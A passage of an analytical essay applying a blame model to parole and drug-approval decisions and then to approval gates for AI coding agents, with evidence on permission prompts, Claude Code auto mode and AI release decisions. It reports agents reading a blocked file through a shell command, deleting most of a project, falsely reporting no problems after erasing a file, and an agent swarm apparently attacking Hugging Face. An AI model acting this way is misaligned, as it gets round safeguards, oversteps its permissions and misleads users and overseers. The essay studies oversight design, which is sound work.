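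Glyn Razzell's case was the first referral to reach a full hearing. A jury convicted him in 2003 of murdering his wife, Linda. He denies killing her and has never disclosed where her body is. He had spent nearly nine years in an open prison, where inmates can work outside, and every professional who advised the board supported his release. In *Secretary of State for Justice v Glyn Razzell*, the judge, Cheema-Grubb (2026), nevertheless concluded in August that "the only safe decision is to refuse parole". The professionals thought he was most likely to be dangerous in a new relationship, and his probation officer conceded that supervisors might not find out about one. The release plan therefore relied on his honesty, and the judge found him fundamentally dishonest.

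The law that Cheema-Grubb applied sets its own approval threshold. The court must be satisfied that there is "no more than a minimal risk" of a further offence causing serious harm, and must quash the release if it is in doubt. It may not weigh the prisoner's interest in freedom against that risk, or consider the years served beyond the minimum term. In the blame model, this amounts to setting *b*, the penalty for a needless refusal, close to zero. Even a judge with no concern for headlines would have to be almost as strict as the frightened parole commissioner, so an observer can learn very little about blame from refusals under this test.

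The minister had much less success with judicial review, an older procedure in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully. In October 2025 the board directed the release of Reginald Zenshen, who had been in prison for murder since the early 1990s. All three professional witnesses had supported his release. In December, while on temporary release, he tried to steal goods worth about £30 from his employer. The board declined to set its decision aside, and in March 2026, eight days after Zenshen left prison, the minister sued. Members of Parliament had written to the ministry with concerns about the release, but that doesn't show their letters prompted the claim.

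The judge, Eady (2026), dismissed the claim in *R (Secretary of State for Justice) v The Parole Board* in June. She thought the theft raised fair questions, but the minister had to show that the board's refusal was irrational, and courts are slow to interfere with the board's judgments about risk. Officials had believed that Zenshen's case came too early for the new referral power, but Eady disagreed because the board's decision became final only in January 2026.

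Judicial review works like the lax reviewer, since it lets through any release a reasonable board could have directed. A referral works more like the cautious one, because the judge decides afresh and doubt counts against release. The two outcomes depended on more than the rules, though, since Zenshen had completed years of treatment for violence, while Razzell had done little of the work psychologists had recommended.

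The referral power may also make the board more cautious, because it can publicly expose a mistaken release but never a mistaken refusal. Panels that dislike public reversal might start refusing more borderline prisoners, much as tennis officials adjusted their close calls once cameras could overturn them. Releases could then fall without the minister using the power. There have been too few referrals to tell whether this is happening.

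### California's governor and drug regulators

California's governor can reverse any grant of parole to someone convicted of murder. For other prisoners, the governor can only ask the parole board's 21 appointed commissioners to review a grant, and a majority of them can reverse it. Parole for a murderer therefore requires two approvals, as in a hierarchy, the second from an elected politician.

Governors have differed greatly in how often they refuse the second approval. Gray Davis, governor from 1999 to 2003, reversed nearly every parole grant to a murderer that reached him, while Jerry Brown, who returned to office in 2011, let most of them stand. They had the same formal power but faced different cases under different law. In 2008 the state's supreme court ruled that the brutality of a crime did not justify refusing parole unless it showed that the prisoner was still dangerous. Some of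 the grants Davis reversed might have survived under that rule, so the contrast between the two may overstate the difference in their attitudes.

Drug regulators have a similar power. They can refuse a company's drug, ask for more trials or restrict its use, but they cannot invent a treatment or make a company apply to sell one. An old, cheap drug that works against a second disease may never reach the regulator for that use, because no company expects to profit from the trials.

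Deaths from approving a harmful drug are also easier to trace than deaths from delaying a useful one. In the early 1960s, doctors traced severe birth defects in thousands of children to thalidomide, a sedative that regulators in many countries had allowed and the United States had not. Suppose instead that a new drug would save 1,000 people a year and kill 20, and that a regulator delays it for two years. The delay causes a net loss of 1,960 lives, but the records list the people who die as victims of their disease. If the drug were approved, each of the 20 deaths a year could be linked to a prescription. Accountable participants in Tetlock and Boettger's experiment faced much the same choice and tended to put off approving new drugs.

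The loss from delaying a drug is easier to estimate than the loss from refusing parole. If the regulator eventually approves the drug, its later results show roughly what earlier approval would have achieved, though there are no such results if the company abandons the drug after a refusal. Patients can also make the loss visible, as AIDS activists did in the late 1980s when they campaigned for faster access to experimental treatments.

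### When the asymmetry is deliberate

A one-sided veto can be sensible if the harm is irreversible and a refusal is not. If a released prisoner kills someone, nobody can undo it, but a board can consider a refused prisoner again. Cheema-Grubb stressed that Razzell could still qualify for release, and listed the evidence that would help him, including work on his behaviour in relationships and proof that he could be open with supervisors when it was against his interests. According to Parallel Parliament, the prison service refers prisoners to the board again every 12 to 24 months after their first review.

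The strength of this defence depends on how long a refusal lasts. Suppose a harmful release does 4 units of harm to society and each year of needless imprisonment does 0.1. If the next review is a year away, release is justified only when the prisoner's risk is below 0.1/4.1, or about 2.4 percent. If it is 15 years away, as it can be in California, the threshold is 1.5/5.5, or about 27 percent. A prisoner with a 10 percent risk should therefore be refused if the next hearing is a year away, but released if it is 15 years away. This somewhat overstates the case for short refusals, because a year's delay may only postpone a harm.

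Repeated reviews are another argument for the veto. A refusal leads to another review, but a release ends the series, so a prisoner needs only one favourable panel. This makes the series a polyarchy. If the cautious reviewer's blocked proposals came back three times, and every review was independent, nearly 4 of the 20 harmful ones would get through and only about 8 of the 980 harmless ones would remain blocked. Razzell won his release at his fourth hearing. William Dunlop, another murderer, won his on his fourth application, according to LBC's *Justice Secretary urges parole board to 'reconsider' release of violent killer*, and the justice secretary then asked officials to look for grounds to challenge the decision. A check on releases alone offsets the advantage that dangerous prisoners gain from repeated attempts. But prisoners can change between hearings, and a later panel may know more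 than an earlier one, so a fourth hearing is not just another chance at the same decision.

The defence is weaker if officials can reverse an approval before much harm occurs. Life prisoners leave on licence, and the minister can recall them to prison. XDW had already been released twice and recalled both times for breaking his licence conditions. Recall can help prevent a crime if warning signs come first. Cheema-Grubb thought some of Razzell's warning signs would be visible only if he reported them himself, which made recall a poor safeguard in his case.

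Moving a prisoner to an open prison is an even smaller step, because staff can watch him and send him back. *Prisoners' Transfers*, published by Parallel Parliament, includes an explanation by the justice minister Levitt (2025) that the Parole Board only advises on these moves and the minister may reject its advice. Its monthly figures show that between April 2024 and March 2025 ministers rejected 63 of 200 recommendations to move people serving imprisonment for public protection, an indefinite sentence. Some of those prisoners might have absconded or hurt someone, but a refusal also prevents the board from learning how the prisoner copes with more freedom.

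In 2022, for example, the board recommended moving Zenshen to an open prison, but the justice secretary at the time refused. He moved in November 2023, after a court overturned the refusal. When the board directed his release two years later, the ministry objected that he had not had enough testing in the community.

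## Approval gates for AI systems, by which errors the reviewer is blamed for

An AI agent can take actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. A programmer working with one can face hundreds of approval prompts in one session, while a justice minister may rule on a few hundred prison transfers a year.

### What happens at an approval prompt

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop coding agents work in. The user sets a task, and a language model proposes an action. The program around the model, called the harness, checks the proposal against its rules. It runs some actions at once, refuses others, and asks the user about the rest. If the user allows the action, the harness runs it with the user's access rights and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next step. After a refusal, the model may try another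 method. In several cases, a harness refused to let an agent open a file with its reading tool, and the agent read the file with a shell command instead.

In one example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace a word in a file outside the project folder. The approval prompt showed a shell script, cut off in the middle, and offered to stop asking about that editing command in future. The script changed one word on one line, but the user had to work that out from the code.

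*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in use show a raw command on a single line, and some ask only whether to allow "this action". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends also showing a plain-language summary, the reasons for the action, how easily the user can undo it, and what happens if nobody answers. It also recommends a "modify" button, which would let the user change the action instead of only approving or rejecting it.

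A reviewer can see a complete command and still not know what it will do. A prompt to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action. In the blame model, this lowers *d*, the chance that a close look spots a harmful case. With *q* = 0.01 and *a* = 4, cutting *d* from 0.8 to 0.05 reduces the gain from looking from 0.032 to 0.002. That is well below the effort of 0.01, so even a reviewer who would suffer badly from a harmful approval has no reason to study such a prompt.

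### Who the reviewer is

The user of an agent can lose their own files if they approve the wrong command and their own time if they block a good one. Approving the wrong command may also hurt their employer or its customers, for example by leaking a password. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, stress that the user must get the task done while also policing the system that is doing it.

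An employee who reviews for others, such as a security engineer who approves what agents may do on a company's servers, doesn't personally lose files or time when a decision is wrong. The employee's own risk depends almost entirely on which errors the employer notices. A body that decides whether to release a new model makes far fewer decisions, each with much larger consequences, and it can also restrict access or order more tests.

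### Reviewers who answer only for harm

Suppose the security engineer faces the parole commissioner's penalties (*a* = 4, *b* = 0.05) but can also pass a request to a superior. If passing it on carries a penalty of 0.02 for effort and embarrassment and removes all the blame, it has the lowest expected penalty whenever the risk is between 0.5 and 60 percent. The engineer would approve requests below that range, block those above it and pass the rest to the superior.

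Users can often turn off a gate that interrupts them too much. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, from February 2024 to March 2026. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, users had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt had not given them enough information, so at least six involved both. One user turned off delete protection so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. But the harness and the model were factors more often than user review, in 218 and 168 reports. The reports can't show how risky it is to skip prompts, because nobody files a report when an unprompted command works.

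According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions with the company's coding agent start with permission prompts bypassed, and 62 percent of users have either bypassed prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

A stricter gate can protect people less if it drives users to bypass it more often. Suppose a gate catches 80 percent of the harmful actions it reviews, and users bypass it in a quarter of sessions. If harmful actions are spread evenly across sessions, the gate catches 60 percent of them overall. A gate that catches 95 percent but drives users to bypass it in half of sessions catches 47.5 percent overall.

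Anthropic faced this trade-off when it built auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both kinds of error. The review starts with a quick filter instructed to err toward blocking, and a second stage reasons more carefully about whatever the filter flags.

| | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 from real use | Dangerous actions let through, of 52 from real sessions |
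|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, adding the second stage would prevent about 809 needless blocks in every 10,000 actions and let through about one additional harmful action. The second stage would be worthwhile unless letting one harmful action through were worse than about 780 needless blocks. Blocking an agent's action also does less harm than refusing parole, because the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully, and intends it for people who would otherwise skip the prompts.

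These figures show the drawbacks of excessive caution, but they don't show that blame causes it, because Anthropic's instructions set how cautious the filter was. The prediction about blame would be wrong if engineers blamed only for harm did not block or escalate more harmless requests than engineers who were also blamed for needless blocks.

### Reviewers who answer for delay

If a reviewer loses something every time they block an action, justified or not, and loses little when they approve a harmful one, the model predicts that they will approve without reading. A developer with a deadline is close to this position. Reading 100 approval prompts for a minute each takes an hour and 40 minutes, while clicking through them at five seconds each takes about eight minutes.

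Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and its earlier account of auto mode gave 93 percent. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the rate alone doesn't show rubber-stamping. The contrast with plans is more informative, because users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before starting work.

The incentive to avoid delay could produce both figures. Rejecting a bad plan saves a hurried developer an hour of wasted work, whereas rejecting a command interrupts work already under way. But plans are also written in ordinary language, so users can spot a bad plan more easily than a bad script. Users may also reject a plan because they want something different, not because they think it is dangerous. Carefully approving a plan can also lead users to stop reading what follows. Mitchell and colleagues cite research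 in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Participants reported that how closely they scrutinised an agent depended on time pressure, trust, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. The paper warns designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. It doesn't separate the effect of time pressure from that of being accountable to someone.

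Researchers could give two teams the same queue of commands, with the same dangerous ones hidden in it, and tell only one team that its manager would see its response times. If both teams caught the same number of dangerous commands, blame for delay would not explain why people approve commands without reading them.

### Reviewers who answer for both

A reviewer who is blamed for either mistake has the strongest reason to read carefully, but may read only the agent's own summary when time is short. Suppose reading the whole proposal takes an effort of 0.01 and catches 80 percent of harmful cases, while reading the summary takes 0.001 and catches 30 percent. If *a* is 4 and one case in 100 is harmful, the gain after subtracting effort is 0.022 for the full proposal and 0.011 for the summary, so the reviewer reads the full proposal. If a busy day triples the effort of both, the gains fall to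 0.002 and 0.009, and the reviewer reads only the summary.

How much this matters depends on whether the agent's summary is accurate. In cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent responded to the damage, 68 percent of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and 11 percent gave a false account. One erased a file and, just afterward, reported that no problems had occurred. Public reports of damage overrepresent failures, so agents' summaries are presumably more accurate in ordinary work, and reviewers learn to trust them as a result.

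In auto mode, Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the results of its commands, the reviewer did worse at catching dangerous actions. A human reviewer might resist persuasion better than a model, but most approval prompts that give people more information do it by showing them more of what the agent wrote.

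Experienced users working on projects they care about come closest to answering for both errors. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

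The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of care than it looks. People who approve every step can refuse a bad one, so they seldom need to interrupt. They would interrupt more once they stopped approving each step, even if they scrutinized the agent less overall. People interrupted most often to give missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions). Another 17 percent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and neither reason is mainly about preventing harm.

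People seem to do less close review on harder tasks, where it takes more effort. In Anthropic's data from other companies' software, 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks appeared to have some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on complex ones. Anthropic's own model classified each action in isolation and could not see any later review. Only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible, so much of the missing review may not have been worth doing.

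The claim about reviewers who are blamed for both errors would be wrong if, given plenty of time, they read no more than other reviewers. Attaching a misleading summary to a dangerous command would test the rest of the claim. Reviewers short of time should miss the command more often than reviewers with plenty of time, and the gap should be smaller when there is no summary.

### Reviewers who answer for neither

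When neither mistake has consequences for the reviewer, the reviewer will probably take whichever action is easiest. A large experiment by Anthropic comes close to this situation. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to use Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, and the testers had no projects of their own to lose. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

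The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode's reviewer, judging the same commands, blocked 937.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Blame did not change in between, so approval fatigue lowers the catch rate independently of blame. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start, though, which would exaggerate the decline.

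Anthropic concludes that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. It has a commercial interest in that answer, because users who don't have to approve each step let the agent work for longer. Developers protecting their own code would probably catch more than the testers did. Data from real use support the same conclusion as the experiment, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

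People with no stake can do better than the testers did when the prompt is clearer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described spending, sending, deleting and reading private information in plain words. One group was asked to approve each action, another had a model review the actions, and a third first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action.

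The group with standing rules did worst. Yan's figures imply that it blocked about 40 percent of the excessive actions, compared with about 60 percent in the group that reviewed each action and about 54 percent with the model. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133. Fatigue alone doesn't seem to explain this, because the group with rules saw about 11 prompts on average and the group that reviewed every action saw 18. Participants who had written rules may have felt they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't test this.

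Defaults also have less influence than the prediction suggests when they burden users. Claude Code used to require approval for each action by default, and many users moved away from that setting as they gained experience. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans, but kept any default that users had set themselves. If defaults determine what people with little at stake do, most of them will now stay in auto mode and take whatever risks Anthropic's reviewer allows. Randomly assigning the default would be a better test. The claim would fail if people with nothing to lose made the same decisions under either default.

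### Release decisions at AI companies

A company deciding whether to release its own AI system sees the cost of delay immediately, when rivals launch first and customers leave. Harm from a release may appear only later, and may fall on someone else. The parole board is in the opposite position. The model therefore predicts that an AI company will lean toward release until people can see harm and trace it to the company.

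In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it expects as its models become more capable, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That is what the model predicts when a rival makes delay more damaging to the company. The change can also be defended on grounds other than self-interest, since a pause prevents little harm if another company releases a similar model anyway.

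OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concluded that a swarm of the company's own agents was probably behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), held back its largest planned run until August 28. In late September it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

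This sequence fits the prediction, but it would also fit a company that cared only about safety. The attack raised *a* by making harm more embarrassing for OpenAI. It also raised *p* by giving OpenAI evidence that its agents were more dangerous than it had thought. The failed tests of GPT-6.1 Astra raised *p* again. The increase in either *a* or *p* could have pushed the model over the threshold for release.

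Between those two events, on September 3, OpenAI also began offering GPT-6 Astra to selected customers, two days after naming it the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk. A release seven weeks after the attack would be surprising if fear of blame were the only factor. OpenAI may have limited access to reduce both the danger and the losses from delay.

Two companies' decisions can show that the explanation is possible and that companies under competitive pressure sometimes hold back a planned model. They can't show that blame made the difference, particularly since these cases are memorable partly because they fit the explanation. A stronger study would examine all the release decisions at several companies, with the test results available at the time, and check whether similar results led to different decisions before and after a public incident. Much of that evidence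 is inside the companies, and their public accounts of why they held a model back are also meant to reassure people.

### What the law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk, such as recruitment software and some tools that predict reoffending. Article 14 places the duty first on the company that builds the system, which must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the law, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's outputs, disregard or reverse them, and intervene. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces on camera, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

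These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Any change Article 14 has made to reviewers' behaviour so far must therefore have come from preparation for it. Most coding agents fall outside the high-risk categories anyway.

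Green objects that laws of this kind shift blame from the people who choose a system to the people who operate it. After the mistaken facial recognition arrest in Detroit, all three companies behind the software blamed the officers for how they investigated. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green argues that the chief and the vendors, who chose to put such a system into use, bore more of the responsibility.

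In the blame model, when a prompt tells the reviewer so little that *d* is 0.05, the penalty for a harmful approval would have to reach 20 to justify an effort of 0.01 on looking closely. At much lower penalties, the reviewer would already do better to refuse everything or find a way around the gate. Punishing such a reviewer makes them more cautious without helping them tell good proposals from bad ones. Whoever designs the prompt can raise *d*, and under Green's argument they should answer for it.

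Green would require an agency to justify in writing its decision to use an algorithm, show evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval before starting. This would put the burden on leaders, though it suits a welfare office better than a programmer choosing software for a laptop. Programmers can also back up their files and restrict what an agent can access, so they have more control than the Detroit detective did. Article 14's duty on builders answers part of the objection, provided regulators enforce it and don't treat a person's presence as proof of oversight. Green doubts that better training or design would be enough, because even perfect reviewers would not examine the decision to adopt the system.

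### Remedies at the gate

Recording needless blocks would make *b* more visible. Unlike a parole board, a company can often find out what a blocked command would have done by running it on a copy. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, runs commands without asking and holds all the changes until the user accepts or discards them, so the user reviews what happened to the files instead of guessing from a script. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and undid the damage themselves in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed fewer user interactions and agents succeeded as often as before. This works only for actions a user can undo. Nobody can take back a password that an agent has read and sent, so YoloFS still asks before an agent reads sensitive files.

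If a trial run is impossible, an employer could have a second person judge a random sample of the reviewer's blocks. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. This distinction would also help the second person, because a block meant to change the agent's method isn't a mistake even if the blocked command was harmless.

Anthropic's experiment also shows how to plant test cases safely, by changing the text the reviewer sees without running any command. A gate that did this in daily use should include harmless commands that look alarming as well as dangerous ones that look routine. Otherwise a reviewer who blocked everything would get a perfect score. Individual scores would still be rough. If one prompt in 50 were a test, a reviewer who answered 200 prompts a week would see 20 tests in five weeks, and catching ten of them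 would be consistent with a true catch rate of about 30 to 70 percent. Employers should therefore use these scores to judge teams or prompt designs before individuals.

If planted tests are much more common than real dangers, a reviewer who spots something alarming will assume it is a test, block it and tell nobody, so reviewers should have to report every dangerous command they block. Tests also add prompts, and the number of prompts already seems to be part of the problem. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and training them to notice their own fatigue. In Anthropic's experiment, even a fresh reviewer caught only about 17 percent of dangerous commands, so rotation without better prompts or stronger incentives would not fix such a gate.

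The remaining remedy is to separate the reviewer from whoever benefits from approval. Auto mode takes the decision away from a user who wants the task finished, but gives it to a model run by the company that sells the agent. Anthropic partly addressed this by having Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test auto mode with attacks that Anthropic never saw, though Anthropic still chose the tester and decided what to publish. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode using a separate set of attacks that Apollo had shared, auto mode caught about half of the hidden attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught.

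Independence can also bias a reviewer toward blocking too much. A security engineer who reports to someone outside the product team gains nothing when an agent finishes its work, so they have less reason to approve harmful actions, but they also lose nothing by blocking harmless ones. If they are blamed only for harm, requests will pile up with their superiors and the product team will look for ways around the gate. An employer who moves the reviewer out of the team should start counting needless blocks at the same time, and let the team challenge them before someone who is accountable for both needless blocks and harmful approvals.
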